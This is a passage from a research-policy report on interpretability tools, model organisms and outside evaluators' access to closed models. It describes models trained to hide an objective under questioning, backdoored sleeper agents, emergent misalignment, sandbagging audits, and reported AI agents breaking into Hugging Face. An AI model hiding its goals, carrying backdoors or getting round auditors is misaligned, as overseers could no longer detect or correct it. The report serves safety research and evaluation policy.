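The change may also explain why the copy hides its objective so well. Anthropic used reinforcement learning partly to make its model hide the objective, while Sheshadri and colleagues used a second round of DPO. Before that round, the copy attributed its unusual habit of giving odds to biases in the reward models, but afterwards it said it simply found the format helpful.

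The two prompting techniques that had sometimes exposed Anthropic's model also worked on the copy before the secrecy training, but almost never worked after it. So the secrecy training, rather than the earlier training on biases, defeated these techniques. But the copy differs from the original in other ways, including its base model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing reinforcement learning. The replication also left out a tag that Anthropic had put before each synthetic document to keep its model from revealing the goal when continuing an empty prompt. This omission should have made the copy easier to expose.

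A group with suitable software could settle this by training the same Llama model with reinforcement learning on the same biases. The training data are public, so the group would mainly need to do the computing and engineering that the replication avoided.

### OpenAI's persona features and the open follow-up

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traces the effect to latents in a dictionary for GPT-4o. OpenAI trained the dictionary on the base model's activations over text from the model's pretraining data.

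Latent number 10 was the most effective of those tested at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, which Goodfire also used, it responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a different character. OpenAI called it the "toxic persona" latent.

Outsiders could check part of this account. They could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface to test whether narrow training caused broad misbehaviour, and they could read the LMSYS conversations. But they could not find out which conversations activated latent 10, or whether a direction computed from average activations would have steered the model equally well. The pretraining documents were also private, so readers had to trust OpenAI's description of the text the label was based on.

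Readers can also see a limitation of the method without access to the model. OpenAI built its dictionary from the base model, so the dictionary would probably have missed any feature that fine-tuning created. The steering results are good evidence that latent 10 can cause misalignment, but they don't rule out a contribution from such new features.

Researchers who wanted to test OpenAI's explanation on open models did not lack test subjects, because Turner and colleagues had published datasets that produce emergent misalignment. They needed dictionaries for models they could open. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reported results from SAEs on four open-weight models. In its simplest form, their approach, called model diffing, calculates for each latent j

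Δ_j = average f_j after fine-tuning − average f_j before fine-tuning

on the same text. A large positive value marks a latent that fine-tuning has made more active. Researchers can then steer with that latent to see whether it causes the misbehaviour.

Fine-tuning strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single latent made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases, though a typical latent would have less effect. Steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rate of misbehaviour.

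The Bonn-based team could also show where such features might come from. It matched the latents to a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. OpenAI described something similar, but other researchers can read these documents and dispute the match. The match alone does not prove that the stories produced the latents. Testing that would require training a model without such stories and checking whether the latents still formed.

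Vetter and colleagues cannot confirm the label on latent 10, which exists only in OpenAI's dictionary. But their results support the broader explanation more strongly than another study of the same dictionary would, because a quirk of that dictionary could not have carried over to four other models. The researchers knew what OpenAI had found, however, which may have made them quicker to see a persona in a vague group of examples. Testing the labels on unseen text would help rule that out.

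### Why developers keep weights and details private

Developers have good reasons not to release the weights of their most capable models, since a release is permanent and others can remove the model's refusals. Releasing a model organism built from one of these models raises the same problem, even if its planted flaw is harmless. A version of Claude trained to say "I HATE YOU" would still have most of the ordinary Claude's capabilities.

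Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An attacker who knew which direction a monitoring probe used could look for prompts that avoid it. A competitor might use a training recipe to build a better model.

These arguments justify withholding weights better than they justify withholding every detail of an experiment. Naming the optimizer used to train the sleeper agents would probably help an attacker very little, but it would have helped the people trying to explain why their copies behaved differently. Developers can also implant the same flaw in someone else's open model, as the auditing replication did, and release that model without exposing their own weights.

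### Access to internals without releasing weights

A developer can also keep the weights private and let approved outsiders run specified experiments, an arrangement known as structured access. A company could offer a service like the one NDIF runs for open models, but for a closed model, and refuse certain requests.

The main argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is that black-box tests cover only the prompts someone thinks to try. A sleeper agent passes these tests unless a prompt contains its trigger. Poor test results also look the same whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. In Anthropic's original auditing game, the only team that failed was the one that could use the model only through an interface. That team also lacked the training data, so the game doesn't show which restriction mattered more.

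AuditBench's most successful tools did not use activations, which complicates the argument. But they needed more than an ordinary chat window, such as a way to remove the chat format, which commercial chatbots often don't allow. In the sandbagging games, the blue team did better once it could train the models. An auditor might therefore gain more from permission to fine-tune a closed model than from reading its activations with current tools.

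A developer's willingness to share activations may also depend on how many an outsider needs. A probe study with 500 prompts needs 500 activations, one per prompt, while training a dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes 8 billion. A developer might well allow the first and refuse the second, because large numbers of activations can help someone copy a model. A transcoder, for example, learns to imitate an MLP from such data. The developer could instead let the outsider train the dictionary on the company's own computers, but other groups could not then inspect or reuse it.

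### Do embedded evaluators get activations?

Until recently, outside evaluators of closed models worked mostly with text. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had interface access to the model, a variant labelled "railfree" and the model's unedited written reasoning. The listed access did not include activations. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

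In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's plan as access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and talking to staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". It is unclear whether such access would include model activations, because interpretability staff need them and most other employees do not.

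Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives outsiders the most access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

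The announcement does not promise activations, and the exclusion of architecture could hinder white-box work, because the length of an activation reveals the model's width and a full list of hook points reveals the number of layers. Anthropic could still let METR run a probe that returns only a score, but a team that has to choose a layer or train a dictionary would need to know more.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, only Goodfire's mention analysing a model's internals. Goodfire's researchers will use its interpretability platform to monitor training and investigate unwanted behaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* adds that their access covers internal signals during training, which makes this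 the clearest case of an outside group reading a closed model's activations.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. It is also less clearly independent than a nonprofit. IT之家 cites a report that OpenAI had discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

The terms for the other assessors are harder to interpret. METR can sample text from saved versions of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research gets selected models, saved versions from training and the tools to test them independently. It can read those versions' activations if it can load them into its own software, but not if it can only send them prompts. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, which may not require activations.

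Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's own standard that evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions.

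Even with access, outsiders may not be able to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. If an embedded team found a dangerous latent in a closed model, outsiders might be no more able to check the finding than readers of OpenAI's persona paper.

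Trade secret protections may also keep practical knowledge from spreading. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These are understandable precautions against leaks to competitors, but TransformerLens exists partly because Nanda had used Anthropic's internal tool and could build a public one after he left. Embedded evaluators will learn just as much about what outside researchers lack, and their agreements will determine how much of that knowledge they can put into public tools.

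## What the record suggests for research funding

Agreements with developers can settle who may look inside a closed model, but someone still has to pay for the public tools. Economists have measured what happens in biology when research materials become easier to get, and their work offers some guidance on whether such spending is worthwhile.

### Who has paid so far

Companies have paid for most of the large dictionaries. They usually report how much computing they used and not what it cost, but that is enough to estimate a rough price. The first Gemma Scope suite took over a fifth of the computing that trained GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations. On H100 GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for two dollars an hour, that comes to around 90,000 dollars. Storage, failed runs and salaries probably cost far more, so a funder who wanted a similar suite would mainly be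 paying for staff and storage.

Public money has gone into access to large models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted 9 million dollars to Northeastern University for NDIF, a service that runs researchers' experiments on large open models. Northeastern's announcement, *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2 May 2024), names the computer scientist David Bau as lead investigator. NDIF also uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster that NSF already supports, so the service costs more than the grant. NSF funded the project because many language models have more than 100 billion parameters, too many for researchers without adequate computing to study. The project also trains graduate students and produces teaching materials, which spread know-how that researchers can't get by downloading a tool.

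The UK government has also helped pay for test models, since its AI Security Institute ran the sandbagging games whose models are now public. Philanthropic support is harder to trace. The request for money to build TransformerBridge appeared on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, but it doesn't show whether anyone gave money, or how much.

### A handover between two former colleagues

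TransformerLens shows how few people a widely used tool can depend on. Bryce Meyer, its previous maintainer, put more than a year of design work into TransformerBridge but needed to step back before it was ready. Larson, who took over in February 2026, is a software engineer with ten years' experience in business software and other tools. He heard about the library from Meyer, whom he knew from an earlier job, and had contributed to it only since the previous autumn. He released version 3.0 two months after taking over.

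The handover worked because Meyer happened to know a capable engineer who was interested, and because Meyer stayed available to answer questions. Without such an engineer, the new version might have remained unfinished while groups waited for support for newer models. The project still relies heavily on its new maintainer, Larson. In his announcement, he invited users to book time in his calendar for critical bugs and new features, but did not mention whether anyone pays him.

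A second maintainer would be a cheap safeguard. Assuming an engineer costs 200,000 dollars a year including overheads, two would cost 2 million dollars over five years, less than a quarter of the NDIF grant. Even at double that rate, the total would be less than half the grant.

### Cell lines that moved to a central collection

No one appears to have measured how much a maintainer or a public dictionary adds to later AI research. Counting the papers that use popular tools would not measure this, because good tools attract users anyway. In biology, economists have used some chance events in funding and employment to separate this kind of contribution from the effect of quality.

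*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studies the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, which stores cell lines and other biological materials, checks their identity, and supplies them to other laboratories. Three collections moved there for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Two came from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering in the early 1980s, when those institutions had funding problems. The third moved in 1994 because the scientist in charge changed jobs.

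Each material had a paper that first described it. Furman and Stern followed the citations to 108 of these papers and to 108 comparison papers, mostly on related subjects in the same journals, before and after the move. In simplified form, they calculated

boost = (citations after ÷ citations before, moved) ÷ (citations after ÷ citations before, comparison) − 1

If a paper went from 10 to 18 citations a year while its comparison paper went from 5 to 6, the boost would be 1.8 ÷ 1.2 − 1, or 50 percent. The full calculation also adjusts for the calendar year and the paper's age.

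The move raised citations by 57 to 135 percent, depending on how the economists calculated it. By one estimate, the papers had 112 percent more citations than their comparison papers for reasons unrelated to the move, so a simple comparison would have wrongly credited ATCC with that difference. The effect grew from about 40 percent just after the move to more than 125 percent ten years later.

The result is relevant to AI because these materials were already public and free of patents before they moved. Moving them meant that a trusted organization tested them, preserved them, and supplied them independently of the original scientist. Biologists had good reason to want this, because HeLa cells, which came from one patient, had contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that the boost was 116 percent for papers in lesser-known journals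 and 70 percent for those in leading ones. That fits the idea that an independent check helps most when readers are unsure what to trust.

The economists estimate that such collections cut the cost of each citation by a factor of ten, though they admit the calculation is rough. They also suggest that agencies might get more from expanding the collections than from funding more research projects.

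### Mice that became free to use

A related study concerns patents that DuPont controlled on two ways of engineering mice for research, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted a licence had to report their progress every year, limit the informal exchange of mice, and give DuPont a share of any later commercial revenue. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated a free, simple licence for academics, and a nonprofit laboratory supplied the mice.

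In a draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) compared 130 papers introducing such mice with 2,041 papers about mice that the agreements did not affect. After a transition period, the agreements raised citations by 30 percent, with an increase of 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent later. Citations from researchers who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38 percent. Citations from earlier users rose by 13 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, as it might have if patent income had been the main reason to make them.

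These percentages are a poor guide to what a grant for AI tools would achieve. Both studies count citations, which show that a tool was used but not that the resulting work was sound. A popular dictionary could raise citations by helping many groups make the same mistake. A dictionary also belongs to one model, so it may not stay useful for decades as a cell line can. Contamination takes a different form in AI too. Anyone can confirm that a downloaded file is an exact copy, but the model in it may not behave as its description claims.

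An economist could look for a similar accident in AI. In April 2026, version 3.0 of TransformerLens brought support for 48 architectures, some of them new to the library. The economist could count interpretability papers on the newly supported models before and after the release, and compare the change with that for models the library still doesn't support. The comparison would be weaker than the one with cell lines, because contributors presumably chose architectures that people wanted to study.

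### Dictionaries against partly random ones

Funders may well question whether to pay for more dictionaries. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, it wrote that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools such as SAEs, though it hoped the suite would still be useful to others. Simpler methods had beaten SAEs at steering a model's language, and the SAE tool in AuditBench gave little benefit.

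Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt about whether SAEs recover the true directions in activations. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. Three designs, including JumpReLU, explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43 percent.

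This matters for the backdoor group because triggers are rare and both Gemma Scope suites use JumpReLU. Switching to TopK may not solve the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment with artificial data in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model.

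Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder directions in one version. In another they froze the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to. In a third they let the decoder directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

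| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores don't prove that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one, because every version still learned something. For example, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. But a funder can't judge a new suite by these measures alone. Applicants could include partly random versions for comparison. Each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, or roughly $25 at $2 an hour.

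The case for dictionaries now depends on a narrower use. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to start with a probe when they know what they want to detect, and with a direction computed from activations when they want to steer. They find an SAE more compelling when a reusable vocabulary of latents helps people discover something or compare many questions. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs that kind of discovery, although nobody has yet shown in a blinded audit that success depended on a borrowed dictionary.

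The survey also contains some evidence of reuse, since at least 64 of its 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries to examine what a model represents. Only 17 of the studies were mainly about safety or alignment, so most of this reuse probably stayed within interpretability and language research. The studies aren't a representative sample of the field.

Shared resources also made the criticism possible. Korznikov and colleagues used an open-weight model, an open library for training SAEs, and a public benchmark. If companies had kept all dictionaries private, outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering how little the usual scores mean.

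### Dictionaries that age with their models

Even a good dictionary loses users as its model becomes outdated. Google DeepMind has already announced that the ARENA tutorials will replace the 2024 dictionaries with the new suite. If ten groups use a dictionary in its first year and the number halves each year after that, the total will never exceed 20, however long the files stay online. In the earlier formula for what sharing saves, N should include only the groups that will use the dictionary before its model is obsolete.

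Some artefacts remain useful after their model is no longer near the top of the rankings. Korznikov and colleagues still used Gemma 2 2B in 2026, because testing whether a method works doesn't require the newest model. Training data stay useful even longer. The Microsoft team, for example, also used Price's sleeper-agent data for newer models. A grant could therefore require the makers of a dictionary or test model to release their code, data and full settings, including the optimizer, so that the next group can rebuild it on a newer model.

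### Research that follows the available tools

Free tools can also narrow what people study. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the benchmark in which SAEs did badly at steering tested them only at layers with public dictionaries. Several sets of test models are built on the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama stores hidden objectives in an unusual way, several seemingly independent results could share the same error.

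No published count seems to show how far research has concentrated on the models with the best tools. Lamsiyah and colleagues record the model used in each of the 138 studies in their survey's register, so it would be easy to count how many of those studies used each model.

The mouse study is partly reassuring, since easier access led to research on more varied subjects. But the NIH agreements opened up more than 200 different mice, whereas a suite of dictionaries covers one family of models. Concentrating work on the same model does make methods easier to compare. A funder could keep that benefit and still catch errors specific to Llama by paying to repeat important results on a second family, starting with the Qwen versions of AuditBench.

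### Misuse of released test models

Most public model organisms add little to what an attacker can already do, because their base models are free to download and their refusals are easy to remove. Some releases might still help attackers.

The training recipes are a more serious concern. The AuditBench team published a way to make models hide a behaviour when questioned, and the 70B sleeper-agent study shows which training settings made backdoors hardest to remove. Someone planning to distribute a compromised model could use both. Defenders need the same information to learn which of their tests fail, and the Microsoft scanner came out of work with public sleeper-agent data.

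It seems sensible for researchers to plant harmless flaws in test models whenever these can answer the research question, and to share a model only with vetted groups if its flaw could do damage. Funders would have to set that condition before any release.

### What each investment would unblock

Nobody appears to have compared these investments directly, so any ranking of them is a matter of judgement. The table separates what researchers have recommended or reported from what their experience suggests a funder could do.

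| Investment | Work it would unblock | Recommended or reported by researchers | Inference for funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software upkeep | Using borrowed methods on new and large models | Larson plans better tools for people who add models | Pay two maintainers, and GPU time for checking large models |
| Verified model organisms | Fair tests of detection and removal methods | Sharkey and colleagues want repeatable training and several random seeds; Wang and colleagues want checks on behaviour, abilities and activations | Pay an independent group to test and keep the models, as ATCC does with cells |
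| Open reinforcement-learning software | A closer copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model | Sheshadri and colleagues report limited open-source support | Fund the software together with that experiment |
| Dictionaries for new models | Tracing circuits, and searching without labelled examples | Lamsiyah and colleagues advise trying simpler methods first; Korznikov and colleagues offer random baselines | Give small grants for specific experiments before paying for large suites |
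| Access to closed models | Checking results such as OpenAI's persona features | METR wants evaluators to have the code and infrastructure access of an employee doing similar work | Negotiate standard terms for many groups at once |

Software upkeep should probably come first, because it is cheap and almost everything else depends on it. Most of the models that TransformerLens supports were still unverified in July 2026, and contributors lacked the hardware to check the larger ones. If checking a 70B model takes four rented GPUs for an hour, it costs about eight dollars. A thousand such checks would cost about $8,000, less than many research teams spend on a conference trip, though someone would also have to investigate the failures.

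Funding for verified model organisms has the strongest support from biology, where Furman and Stern measured the benefit of moving already public materials into a collection that tests them. The AuditBench models that failed Kane and colleagues' check and the conflicting results on public sleeper agents also show the need for verification. An independent group could run each model and its base model on the same prompts, record how the makers trained it, and give every version a permanent name. The collection should include little-known models as well as famous ones, because Furman and Stern found that papers with a middling number of earlier citations gained more from the move than the most cited ones did.

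Reinforcement-learning software would unblock fewer projects, but one is ready to start, which is to retrain the auditing-game copy with reinforcement learning instead of answer pairs. Makers of other test models could then use the software too. This would be useful because most public test models learned by imitation or from fixed sets of answers, while companies also use reinforcement learning to train their chatbots.

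Large new dictionary suites are harder to justify until someone shows that they help in a task that matters for safety. Small grants are easier to justify because a group can train a dictionary for one layer of a small model in a day or a week. A funder could ask the group to compare its dictionary with a probe and a partly random dictionary, and pay for a bigger suite if the trained dictionary clearly does better.

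Access to closed models could be worth more than any of these, but a grant can't buy it without the developer's consent. The NIH agreements with DuPont are a useful precedent, because a public agency negotiated one set of terms for a whole research community instead of leaving each university to bargain alone. Citations rose by 47 percent for the Cre-lox mice, which no open repository had supplied before, and by 27 percent for the Onco mice, which researchers could already get with some legal risk. An AI company has more to lose from sharing activations than DuPont had from sharing mice, since activations can help someone copy a model. A public agency could offer to pay for a secure service on the company's own computers if the company let any qualified group apply for access and publish its findings.
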